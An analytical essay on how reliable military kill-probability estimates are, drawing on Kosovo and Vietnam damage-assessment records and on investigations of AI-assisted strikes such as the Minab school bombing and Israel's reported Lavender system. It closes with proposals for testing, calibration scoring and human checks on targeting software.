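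The gap was wider for armoured personnel carriers. NATO judged that it had struck 153 but confirmed only 12 on the ground, according to a British government answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament. If every claimed strike was real, the Serbs must have removed about 72% of the damaged tanks and guns and 92% of the damaged carriers. Carriers are lighter and easier to tow, which fits NATO's explanation. But pilots may also have mistaken more trucks and other vehicles for carriers, which would produce the same pattern.

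A leaked draft made the dispute public in 2000. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reported that investigators had verified 58 strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had called confirmed. The draft listed 14 tanks, 18 personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces. The Pentagon had claimed about 120 tanks, 220 personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery pieces, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*. The Air Force replied that the document was an early working draft of one part of the study, not a suppressed final report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*.

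Accounts also differ on how many bombs hit decoys. A NATO pilot wrote in NDU Press (2019) that he saw more and more decoys as the war went on. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that many of the tanks NATO had supposedly damaged were wooden frames under plastic sheeting. But the investigators identified nine decoys among 181 reports, or 5%. Some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes probably hit decoys too, since a burnt wooden frame leaves little to find weeks later. Even if all 60 did, decoys would account for 38% of the reports, so duplicate reporting and disagreement over missing wrecks would still matter.

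### Decoys and interception rates in Ukraine

Decoys can distort a defender's success rate as well as an attacker's. Ukraine's air force regularly publishes the number of Russian missiles and drones it says it has stopped. Russia mixes cheap decoys with its armed drones, so the overall rate doesn't give the chance of stopping an armed drone.

Suppose Russia sends 60 armed drones and 40 decoys. If the defenders stop 45 armed drones and every decoy, the published rate is 85%, but only 75% of the armed drones are stopped. If better sensors later let the defenders ignore the decoys and stop 55 armed drones, the published rate falls to 55% even though the defence has improved. An analyst therefore has to know whether a published rate includes decoys and whether it counts drones that crashed because of jamming. The figures also come from one side during a war, as Patriot's first success claims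 did.

### Predictions that held up

Some parts of the Vietnam estimate were accurate. The Sparrow's fuze worked 73% of the time in fleet firings at home and 74% in combat. The corresponding figures for the missile and its control system were 37% and 34%. The fleet firings, which used ordinary crews and equipment, were a good guide to these steps. They were a poor guide mainly to the step that depended on what the enemy did and how crews responded.

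Iraqi launches also confirmed intelligence analysts' earlier model-based estimates of the modified Scud's range, payload and accuracy, according to a declassified US assessment in the National Security Archive. Range and payload follow largely from the missile's engine, fuel and weight, and Iraq could not hide where its missiles landed. But the analysts were predicting a weapon's physical performance, and no one had to judge whether a target was real or had been destroyed.

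The record from the 1991 Gulf War is too poor for a clear test of kill probabilities, even for precision bombs dropped on fixed buildings. These should be the easiest case, because the target can't move, planners can survey its position in advance, and the damage is often visible from above. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found many claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs to be overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. The published claims therefore can't establish whether the weapons performed as weaponeers predicted.

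A high success rate doesn't by itself confirm a prediction either. According to Higby, British Harriers fired 27 heat-seeking Sidewinder missiles in the 1982 Falklands War and achieved 19 kills, or 70%. Higby gives no forecast for comparison, so it's unclear whether the missiles did better or worse than predicted.

### How false damage reports reach a model

Training a model on combat data requires a record of which strikes succeeded. That record comes from battle damage assessment, so the model can learn the assessors' mistakes.

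In an invented database of strikes on buildings and mobile launchers, assessors correctly record 95% of real kills for both types of target. They wrongly record a kill after 5% of failed strikes on buildings, which are easy to check, and after 60% of failed strikes on launchers, because a burning decoy looks like a burning launcher.

| Target | True kill rate | Kill rate in the database |
|---|---|---|
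| Buildings | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Launchers | 0.20 | 0.67 |

A model trained on this database would rate a strike on a launcher almost as highly as one on a building, although the building strike is four times as likely to succeed. Adding more records or testing the model on strikes held back from the same database would not reveal the problem, because those records would contain the same kind of false kills.

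If analysts know how often assessors make each mistake, they can work backwards. Let q be the recorded kill rate, s the share of real kills that assessors record, and f the share of failures they wrongly record as kills. The true rate is then

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For the launchers, this gives (0.67 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), or 0.20. But the result is very sensitive to f. If investigators visited the sites of 50 failed strikes on launchers and found that assessors had recorded 30 as kills, the 95% interval for f would be 0.46 to 0.72, and the true kill rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.43. A useful estimate requires far more site visits, which armies can seldom make while the enemy holds the ground.

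Discarding doubtful cases can make an estimate worse. If developers removed the 19 duplicates and the 60 reports that nobody could confirm from NATO's 181 Kosovo reports, 93 of the remaining 102 would be hits, a success rate of 91%. If they instead counted only hits with a wreck on site as successes and all other reports except the duplicates as failures, the rate would be 16%. Neither figure is a kill probability, because the list contains only strikes that pilots had reported as hits. According to the critic's letter, NATO aimed 956 munitions at tanks, so even 93 kills would be about one for every ten munitions.

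The number of attempts can be misleading as well. F-16s fired 36 Sidewinders in the 1991 Gulf War without a kill, while F-15Cs fired 12 and got eight kills. Higby reports that at least 20 of the F-16 launches were accidents caused by a badly designed control stick. A model trained on the totals would count these accidents as failed attempts and predict that the missile almost never works from an F-16. Developers can exclude them only if somebody recorded which launches were accidental.

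A false kill can also damage the recognition model that helped find the target. If assessors record a strike on a wooden decoy as a destroyed launcher, the decoy's picture may enter the training data labelled "launcher". The next version of the model will then be more likely to flag similar decoys, and with higher confidence. Staff have little reason to recheck a target they believe they have destroyed, so the wrong label may stay in the database.

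## What investigations of AI-assisted strikes have found

Investigators and reporters have examined a few strikes in which AI software helped to pick targets, as no machine learning did in Vietnam or Kosovo. None of the public accounts gives a kill probability to compare with the result. They deal mostly with whether the target was what the attackers believed it to be. A kill probability is calculated on the assumption that it was.

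### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The most detailed public account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials spoke anonymously and said they could reveal only part of what they knew.

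The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. In early April the general prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. A UN fact-finding mission later put the toll at 156 or more, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*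 (2026). Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The mission and the prosecutor may have relied on the same list, so their agreement cannot be taken as independent confirmation.

Some early doubts about the toll now look weaker. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who questioned reports that 65 boys had died at what she understood to be a girls' school. If the prosecutor's list is right, 73 of the pupils who died were boys and 47 were girls.

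### How the school kept its military label

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US intelligence had classified the site as a military facility. Public evidence that the building was no longer inside the compound goes back about a decade.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall appears between the school and the base, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images |
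| By 2017 | Commercial satellite images show the walls and separate entrances finished |
| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | A US analyst notices the changes and logs them |
| 2026 | US forces strike the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |

The analyst wrote the 2019 note in a digital tool with no link to the main military intelligence database (MIDB), which supplies the information for targeting. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises press reports on the inquiry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 GAO, the congressional auditor, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

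Repeated reviews give little protection if they all rely on the same record, just as two detectors working from the same image can make the same mistake. Adding reviewers will not reveal the wall if they all read the database entry without opening a photograph.

According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Such imagery would date from about 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the play markings had appeared, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Either nobody examined the pictures for signs of a new use, or somebody did and did not recognise them.

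Database entries for buildings go out of date more slowly than reports of mobile launchers, but for the same reason. If 1% of the sites in a database change use each year and nobody updates the entries, about 10% of them will be wrong after ten years and about 18% after twenty. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data was that old.

### Maven's part

US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old label. The system's output included the site among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each would serve the operation's aims. Much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

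The officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but did not make clear why. This resembles automation bias, except that nobody has shown that the software was designed to give such a warning. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no sign of a fault in its software. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often form their own ideas of what such a tool does.

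### A weapon that worked

On the present evidence, Centcom aimed the missiles at the school site, and they did not stray from the base less than 100 yards away. Officials told Bloomberg that the school site itself was on the target list, and the UN mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school. Some early reports suggested that the missiles had strayed. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays the New York Times, describes the neighbouring military installation as the intended target.

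Suppose, for illustration, that planners had given each missile a 0.90 chance of destroying the building. The chance that at least one of two independent missiles would destroy it would then be 0.99, and the result would fit the prediction. But the chance of destroying a military headquarters there was zero, because the building was a school, and a more accurate missile would still have hit it.

A later check of the weaponeering could also miss the error. An analyst comparing predicted and observed damage would record that the building collapsed as predicted. Unless the database also records whether the target was correctly identified, Minab would count as evidence that the predictions are reliable.

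### Data, haste or missing checks

Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people maintained the data that Maven used. The history of the database entry supports their view, since a correct entry would have kept the school off the list however fast the targeting was done. Armed forces can also make this kind of mistake without AI, as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed.

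The officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry put more weight on haste. They said the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to settle the targets. Maven made that order easier to carry out. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to re-examine the site. Reviewers had already missed the change in the years before the war, when they were under no such pressure.

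Centcom may also have skipped target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would omit this step on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether Centcom started formal vetting.

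Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of their teams by roughly 90% in total, and Centcom's from ten people to one. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory. It would have included mapping the civilian surroundings. Because the school had a website and active social media accounts, the specialists would have had a better chance of finding it than reviewers who relied on the old entry, but the officials could not tell whether their review would have been enough.

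An unnamed defence official has claimed that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. One strike cannot refute this claim, because it is about the average over thousands of strikes. To support it, the Pentagon would need figures for civilian harm in comparable strikes with and without the software.

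Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, sees an older cause, a shortage of targeting specialists. He said the career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism and that he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. If he is right, the shortage began before Maven was in wide use and before Hegseth's cuts. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

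These explanations are compatible. A wrong entry put the school at risk, and haste and missing checks made it less likely that anyone would notice the error. The Pentagon has not released the facts needed to judge how much each contributed.

### What investigators have published

The UN mission reported in September 2026 that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covers the Minab strike and another in Lamerd, where a missile scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the Minab school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Reasonable grounds is a lower standard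 than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Later that month, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom. By September, the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, but the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

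In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by declaring the investigation unfinished. Congress was still negotiating the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

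The public therefore still lacks the facts that would best help decide between the rival explanations. These include which images staff looked at, whether Maven displayed the age of its information, how it ranked the site, whether anyone began the optional vetting, and how long the last reviewer spent on the target.

### The pace of the campaign

The scale of the Iran campaign makes that last question important. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reports that the administration's count had reached 11,000 by the war's 32nd day, an average of about 340 a day.

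In the same broadcast, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, compared the planning with that for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that planning about 1,000 targets then took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, the 2003 planning would have taken 52 to 104 hours of work per target. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have had about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets.

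Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his figures are round. They cover only planning work, so other people may have spent longer on checking. Even so, five minutes leaves time to read a summary of a site but hardly any to question the intelligence behind it.

Speed can also increase the number of mistakes without making any single strike riskier. If 1% of targets are wrongly described, 1,000 strikes will include about ten errors and 11,000 will include about 110. The share for Iran is unknown, because finding it would require investigating a random sample of strikes, and investigators have mostly examined those that caused an outcry.

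### Lavender in Gaza

At Minab, people had written the false description long before AI software used it. In Gaza, a machine-learning system called Lavender reportedly produced the descriptions. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024, after interviewing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose a threshold and treated people above it as potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

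About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand. They judged that about 90% had links to Hamas, and the army then approved Lavender's output for wide use.

This 90% is the share of selected people whom the checkers considered correctly identified. It is not a kill probability, because it does not measure whether a bomb would hit anyone. It also does not show that a person with a score of 90 had a 90% chance of being a militant, which only a calibration test could establish.

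Sampling error is the smallest problem with the figure. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% interval would be 86% to 93%. The definition of a correct answer matters more, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and a person linked to it did not necessarily belong to its armed wing. One source told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run security ministry whom he did not regard as militants. The checkers may also have relied on some of the same surveillance data as Lavender, and so could have repeated its mistakes.

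The rate also depends on the threshold, which the officers said changed during the war. Suppose 10,000 people score above a high threshold and 90% of them are militants. If a lower threshold adds another 10,000 people, half of them militants, the share of correct identifications falls to 70%, although the system itself hasn't changed.

If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly identified. According to the officers, staff often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could catch very few errors. If one in ten of the wrongly identified people were women, the check would reduce the error rate only from 10% to about 9%.

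Abraham's sources said that the army often bombed targets in their homes, after other software signalled that they had arrived. Sometimes the man had already left, and nobody checked again before the strike. A kill probability for the intended militant would have to include this possibility. With an invented 0.80 chance that the person is at home and a 0.90 chance that the bomb kills anyone it is aimed at, the chance of killing an actual militant is

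0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.65

In a further 7% of strikes, the bomb would kill the intended target, but that person would not be a militant. Someone who judged only the weapon would count those strikes as successes. None of these figures includes the other people in the house.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, which contradicts the officers' account of 20-second approvals. Outsiders have neither logs of the reviews nor records of the sample behind the 90% figure, so that figure rests on anonymous testimony.

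### Barisha and al-Qaim

The role of AI in one American strike became public only years later. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts that most US surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle.

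Barakat, the survivor, said the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in Katrina Manson's 2026 book.

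The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the error came when the commander, during a raid, judged the vehicle to be a threat. A test of recognition accuracy would have counted the detection as a success, but the attack might not have happened without that detection. Software that detects more can therefore increase harm if people don't also get better at judging what it has found.

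In February 2024, US forces carried out 85 strikes on Iranian-backed groups in Iraq and Syria, and one killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. An official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped select targets in the operation. The military acknowledged that the strike had probably killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. But it said it could not tell whether the software had played a part in that strike, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, an article on a Russian-language Latvian news site. Without records of when AI was used, even officials with full access cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not.

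### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (The Intercept, 2026), Shabibi also examines whether Maven's arrival in Somalia changed the number of civilians harmed. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with its introduction and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm.

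The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven and how many did. An outside analyst can compare strikes from before and after Maven was introduced, but can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Suppose 50 strikes, half of which used Maven, killed 15 civilians. The total would be the same whether the Maven strikes killed five civilians and the others killed ten, or the reverse.

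The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump signed a directive declaring the country an area of active hostilities. Commanders no longer had to meet the earlier near-certainty standard before a strike. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the directive had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. Looser rules can also increase the number of strikes, so total civilian deaths can rise even if the average strike kills fewer civilians. As a hypothetical example, 20 strikes a year with an average of 0.5 civilian deaths would cause 10 deaths, while 50 strikes with an average of 0.3 would cause 15.

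The software's early history is another reason to doubt that it caused the increase. By Manson's account, analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first models, which were unreliable. Those models are therefore unlikely to have caused many deaths, though later versions may have had more influence.

Shabibi's finding does weaken the claim that AI has already made strikes safer for civilians. The secrecy of the records is also a problem for supporters of that claim, but the Pentagon, unlike Shabibi, could release them.

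### Whether software could have caught the error at Minab

The best argument for more AI in targeting comes from Minab. Much of the evidence that the building was a school was public and easy for a computer to search. Some targeting experts hope that linked databases and automated comparisons with services such as Google Maps will flag such evidence for a person to examine. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no count. It is unclear how many errors they miss or how often they raise false alarms.

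An invented example shows why such a check could still be worth having. Of 1,000 proposed targets, ten are wrongly described. The software flags nine of these and 5% of the correctly described targets, or about 59 in all. At 20 minutes per target, reviewing the flagged ones would take about 20 hours of analysts' time, compared with 333 hours for reviewing all 1,000. Even a force in a hurry could assign 20 analysts to review the flagged targets in about an hour.

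One wrongly described target would remain among the 941 that the software did not flag, and staff who treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is correctly described would strike it. Some Centcom staff already expected Maven to raise such flags before it had the new functions. About 50 of the 59 flags would also be false, so tired reviewers might start to dismiss them.

The check works only where independent information exists. It can easily identify a school that has a website, but not a family sheltering in an empty warehouse, because no map would show them. An enemy can also plant false information, for example by labelling a barracks as a clinic. Some of the benefit needs no AI. In Minab, an ordinary link between two databases would have shown the analyst's 2019 note to the people who chose the targets, seven years before the strike.

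## What testing and rules of use can add

A commander has good reason to rely on a stated probability if similar estimates have been well calibrated in similar conditions. Checking this takes many trials and a reliable record of the results. Without such evidence, better displays, human checks and legal duties can limit the harm caused by a wrong estimate, but can't make the estimate accurate.

### How many trials a claim needs

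Suppose a supplier claims that its software identifies launchers correctly at least 99% of the time. If the true rate were lower, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be less than 0.99ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence in the claim need that chance to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The software therefore has to pass 299 trials without a failure. A test that allows one failure takes 473 trials. A 90% claim needs only 29 trials without a failure, while a 99.9% claim needs almost 3,000. (The 35 firings given earlier for a 90% claim came from a two-sided interval, which is stricter.)

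Such a test also rejects a lot of good software. A program that is right 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a mistake.

The trials must also match the conditions of use. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over five kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, each combination gets 20. Twenty correct answers out of 20 support a claim of only 86% accuracy for that combination. Supporting a claim of 99% for all 15 combinations would take 299 trials each, or 4,485 in total.

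Every new version of a model needs to be tested again. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing rules not set by law. Fitting 299 trials into those 30 days means running about ten a day, which is easy for questions with an answer key. A test of 4,485 trials would require about 150 a day, each in the right conditions and with a known answer. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say its evaluation capacity has not kept up.

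*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for a testing system that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together. The system should also simulate degraded networks and attack the models with hostile inputs. The three-way comparison could show what share of the plans that staff choose with the software's help are workable, a figure missing from the published DASH results.

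### Scoring forecasts against results

Single strikes can't settle whether a kill probability was right, so analysts have to score many forecasts together. A common method is the Brier score. Analysts count a kill as 1 and a failure as 0, take the difference between each stated probability p and the outcome o, square it, and average the results over all N strikes:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and exaggerating the probability raises the expected score. If a strike's true kill probability is 0.70, stating 0.70 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 0.90 gives 0.25.

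Of the two invented forecasters in the opening section, the calibrated one scores 0.160 and the overconfident one 0.241. Someone who gave all 400 of the overconfident forecaster's strikes the same probability, their overall success rate of 52%, would score 0.249. The overconfident forecaster ranks the strikes correctly, but its exaggerated probabilities cancel almost all the benefit of that ranking.

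To score the estimates fairly, staff have to save each one before the strike, along with the kill criterion, the software version and the age of the inputs. Someone who hasn't seen the estimate should then judge the damage. But the record will cover only the strikes that commanders approved. If they reject every strike rated below 0.60, nobody learns whether those ratings were right.

When damage reports are uncertain, testing may not show whether the estimates are accurate. Suppose software rates 100 strikes at 0.90, and investigators confirm 60 kills and 10 failures but cannot determine the outcome of the other 30. The true success rate could be anything from 60% to 90%, so the software's rating could be exactly right or 30 points too high. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 86%, which is close to the rating but is reliable only if the unknown strikes succeeded about as often as the others.

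False reports can also hide overconfidence. With the assessors' error rates from the earlier launcher database, strikes that succeed 70% of the time would appear to succeed about 85% of the time. If software gave those strikes a 0.90 probability of success, its estimate would seem about five percentage points too high instead of 20.

Because armed forces classify most of these estimates and results, outsiders can't calculate the scores. An auditor with access could publish a table giving the number of strikes in each range of stated probability and the share that succeeded. The table might show an enemy how reliable a weapon is. Combining the results for several weapons would reduce that risk but could hide a weapon whose estimates are far too high.

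### What to put on the screen

The simplest improvement is to show the assumptions beside the figure. In the launcher example, the display could read "0.90 if the object is a launcher and has not moved". It could also show a range for the whole strike. The overall figure of 0.33 assumed that launchers stay in one place for 60 minutes on average. If that average could be anywhere from 30 to 120 minutes, the chance of success would range from 0.20 to 0.42. A planner would still need to see any assumptions that the range does not account for, such as clear weather.

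Every input should also carry a date and an expiry time suited to what it describes. With an average stay of 60 minutes and a constant departure rate, the chance that a launcher is still in place drops below 0.80 after 13 minutes. For crews that stay 20 minutes on average, this takes less than five minutes. If 1% of buildings change use each year, a building's record has a 5% chance of being wrong after about five years. When an input expires, the software should request a new observation or lower its estimate, rather than leave a blank that another program reads as zero.

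The date has to be when the target was last observed, not when its record was last reviewed. The Minab entry was reviewed repeatedly, so using the review date would have made it look current.

Lists of protected sites go out of date too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that searches the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the global no-strike list, and users can add newer sources, such as mobile phone locations or recent photographs. Users also choose the search radius and the number of checks. A user in a hurry could therefore get a result showing no protected sites by searching too small an area, and could get around an expiry rule just as easily by extending the time limit.

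Separate figures for identification and weapon effect would help a commander distinguish the risk of striking the wrong target from the risk that the weapon won't have the intended effect. In this invented example, the weapon works equally well against whatever is at the aimpoint.

| Plan | Chance the object is a launcher | Weapon effect | Chance of destroying a launcher | Chance of destroying something else |
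|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

A display that showed only the combined figure of 0.57 would make the plans look equally good. Separate figures would let a commander insist on a high chance of correct identification and accept a lower chance that the weapon has its intended effect, though both figures would still need testing.

### Declining to answer and logging errors

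A confidence threshold can't catch mistakes made with high confidence, so software should also withhold results whenever the sensor, angle or terrain differs from those it was tested on. In the Air Force test that Simpson described, such a rule would have blocked the second sensor's results whatever the stated confidence. CSET similarly recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision-support system. But software restricted this way may give no results in the first days of a war in unfamiliar terrain, so staff need to practice working without it.

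CSET also wants military units to appoint an officer who records software flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. To allow an error rate to be calculated, the log also has to include correct results and the recommendations that staff rejected, since 12 errors could come from 100 uses or 10,000. After the al-Qaim strike, a record of every use would have shown whether Maven had played a part.

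A House Armed Services Committee draft for the 2027 defence act proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. When GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026.

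### Letting confidence decide what people check

If software flags 1,000 possible targets at once and ten analysts spend five minutes on each, the last target waits more than eight hours. Many mobile launchers would be gone by then. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written at the US Army War College in about 2022, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose using analysts' time more selectively. They had not yet tested their design.

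The commander sets a dial from 0 to 100 to show how much risk is acceptable. The recognition software gives its confidence on the same scale. A controller then uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two classes, to classify each number as low, moderate or high. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high.

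Rules written in advance assign each combination a level of human involvement, with 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. In the example, four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The controller averages their results and sets involvement to minimum if the average is below 0.25, maximum if it is above 0.75, and moderate otherwise.

| Human involvement | Checks before the final decision |
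|---|---|
| Maximum | A person verifies the output of every step |
| Moderate | A person inspects the output if the confidence or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold |
| Minimum | None |

In every case, a person makes the final decision to attack.

Suppose a commander with a high risk tolerance receives 100 detections, each with a stated confidence of 90, and the controller sets minimum involvement. If the software is calibrated, ten of the detections are wrong. An officer who catches four in five of the wrong detections and approves all the correct ones approves 92 targets, two of them wrong. If only 25% of the detections are correct, as in Simpson's test, the same officer approves 40 targets, 15 of them wrong. The share of approved targets that are wrong rises from 2% to 38%, but the controller adds no checks because it receives the same stated confidence.

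Moderate involvement might not help, because a stated confidence of 90 could also pass its threshold. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data, and they want analysts to spot-check sensor images and retrain the software. But they treat the software's confidence scores as probabilities. A safer controller would instead use the hit rate from recent checks in the same conditions. Analysts would also inspect a random sample of detections, regardless of score, since even five independent checks would usually reveal a drop in the hit rate to 25%.

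The paper also suggests that a future controller could learn from how often people corrected its earlier decisions. This could be dangerous if busy staff approved almost everything, because the controller would learn to treat checks as unnecessary.

### Legal duties before an attack

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

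A high probability does not by itself satisfy the duty to verify. The commander also has to consider the checks still available. If software estimates a 0.95 probability that a building is a headquarters, and a drone overhead could check in five minutes without added danger, checking is feasible.

US rules of engagement have defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that a target is a legitimate military one, without giving a percentage. People could test a percentage and see what it implies. At exactly 95% certainty per strike, about 50 of 1,000 strikes would hit the wrong target, compared with about ten at 99%. But the appropriate level may depend on who is nearby and how urgent the attack is. A fixed number could also encourage staff to stop checking once the software's score reached it, and it would mean little if the scores were poorly calibrated.

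Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that proportionality requires judgement in each case and that no calculation can settle it. Some armed forces have used a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. With a cutoff of five, 100 strikes that were each expected to kill four civilians could cause 400 deaths without a more senior commander reviewing any of the strikes. A commander may also stick too closely to the software's first casualty estimate after new information arrives.

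That objection applies less to identification, because whether a building is a school is a question of fact. An estimated probability makes sense there, even if it can't replace a check. Testing against outcomes can't settle whether an expected number of deaths is excessive, which is a value judgment.

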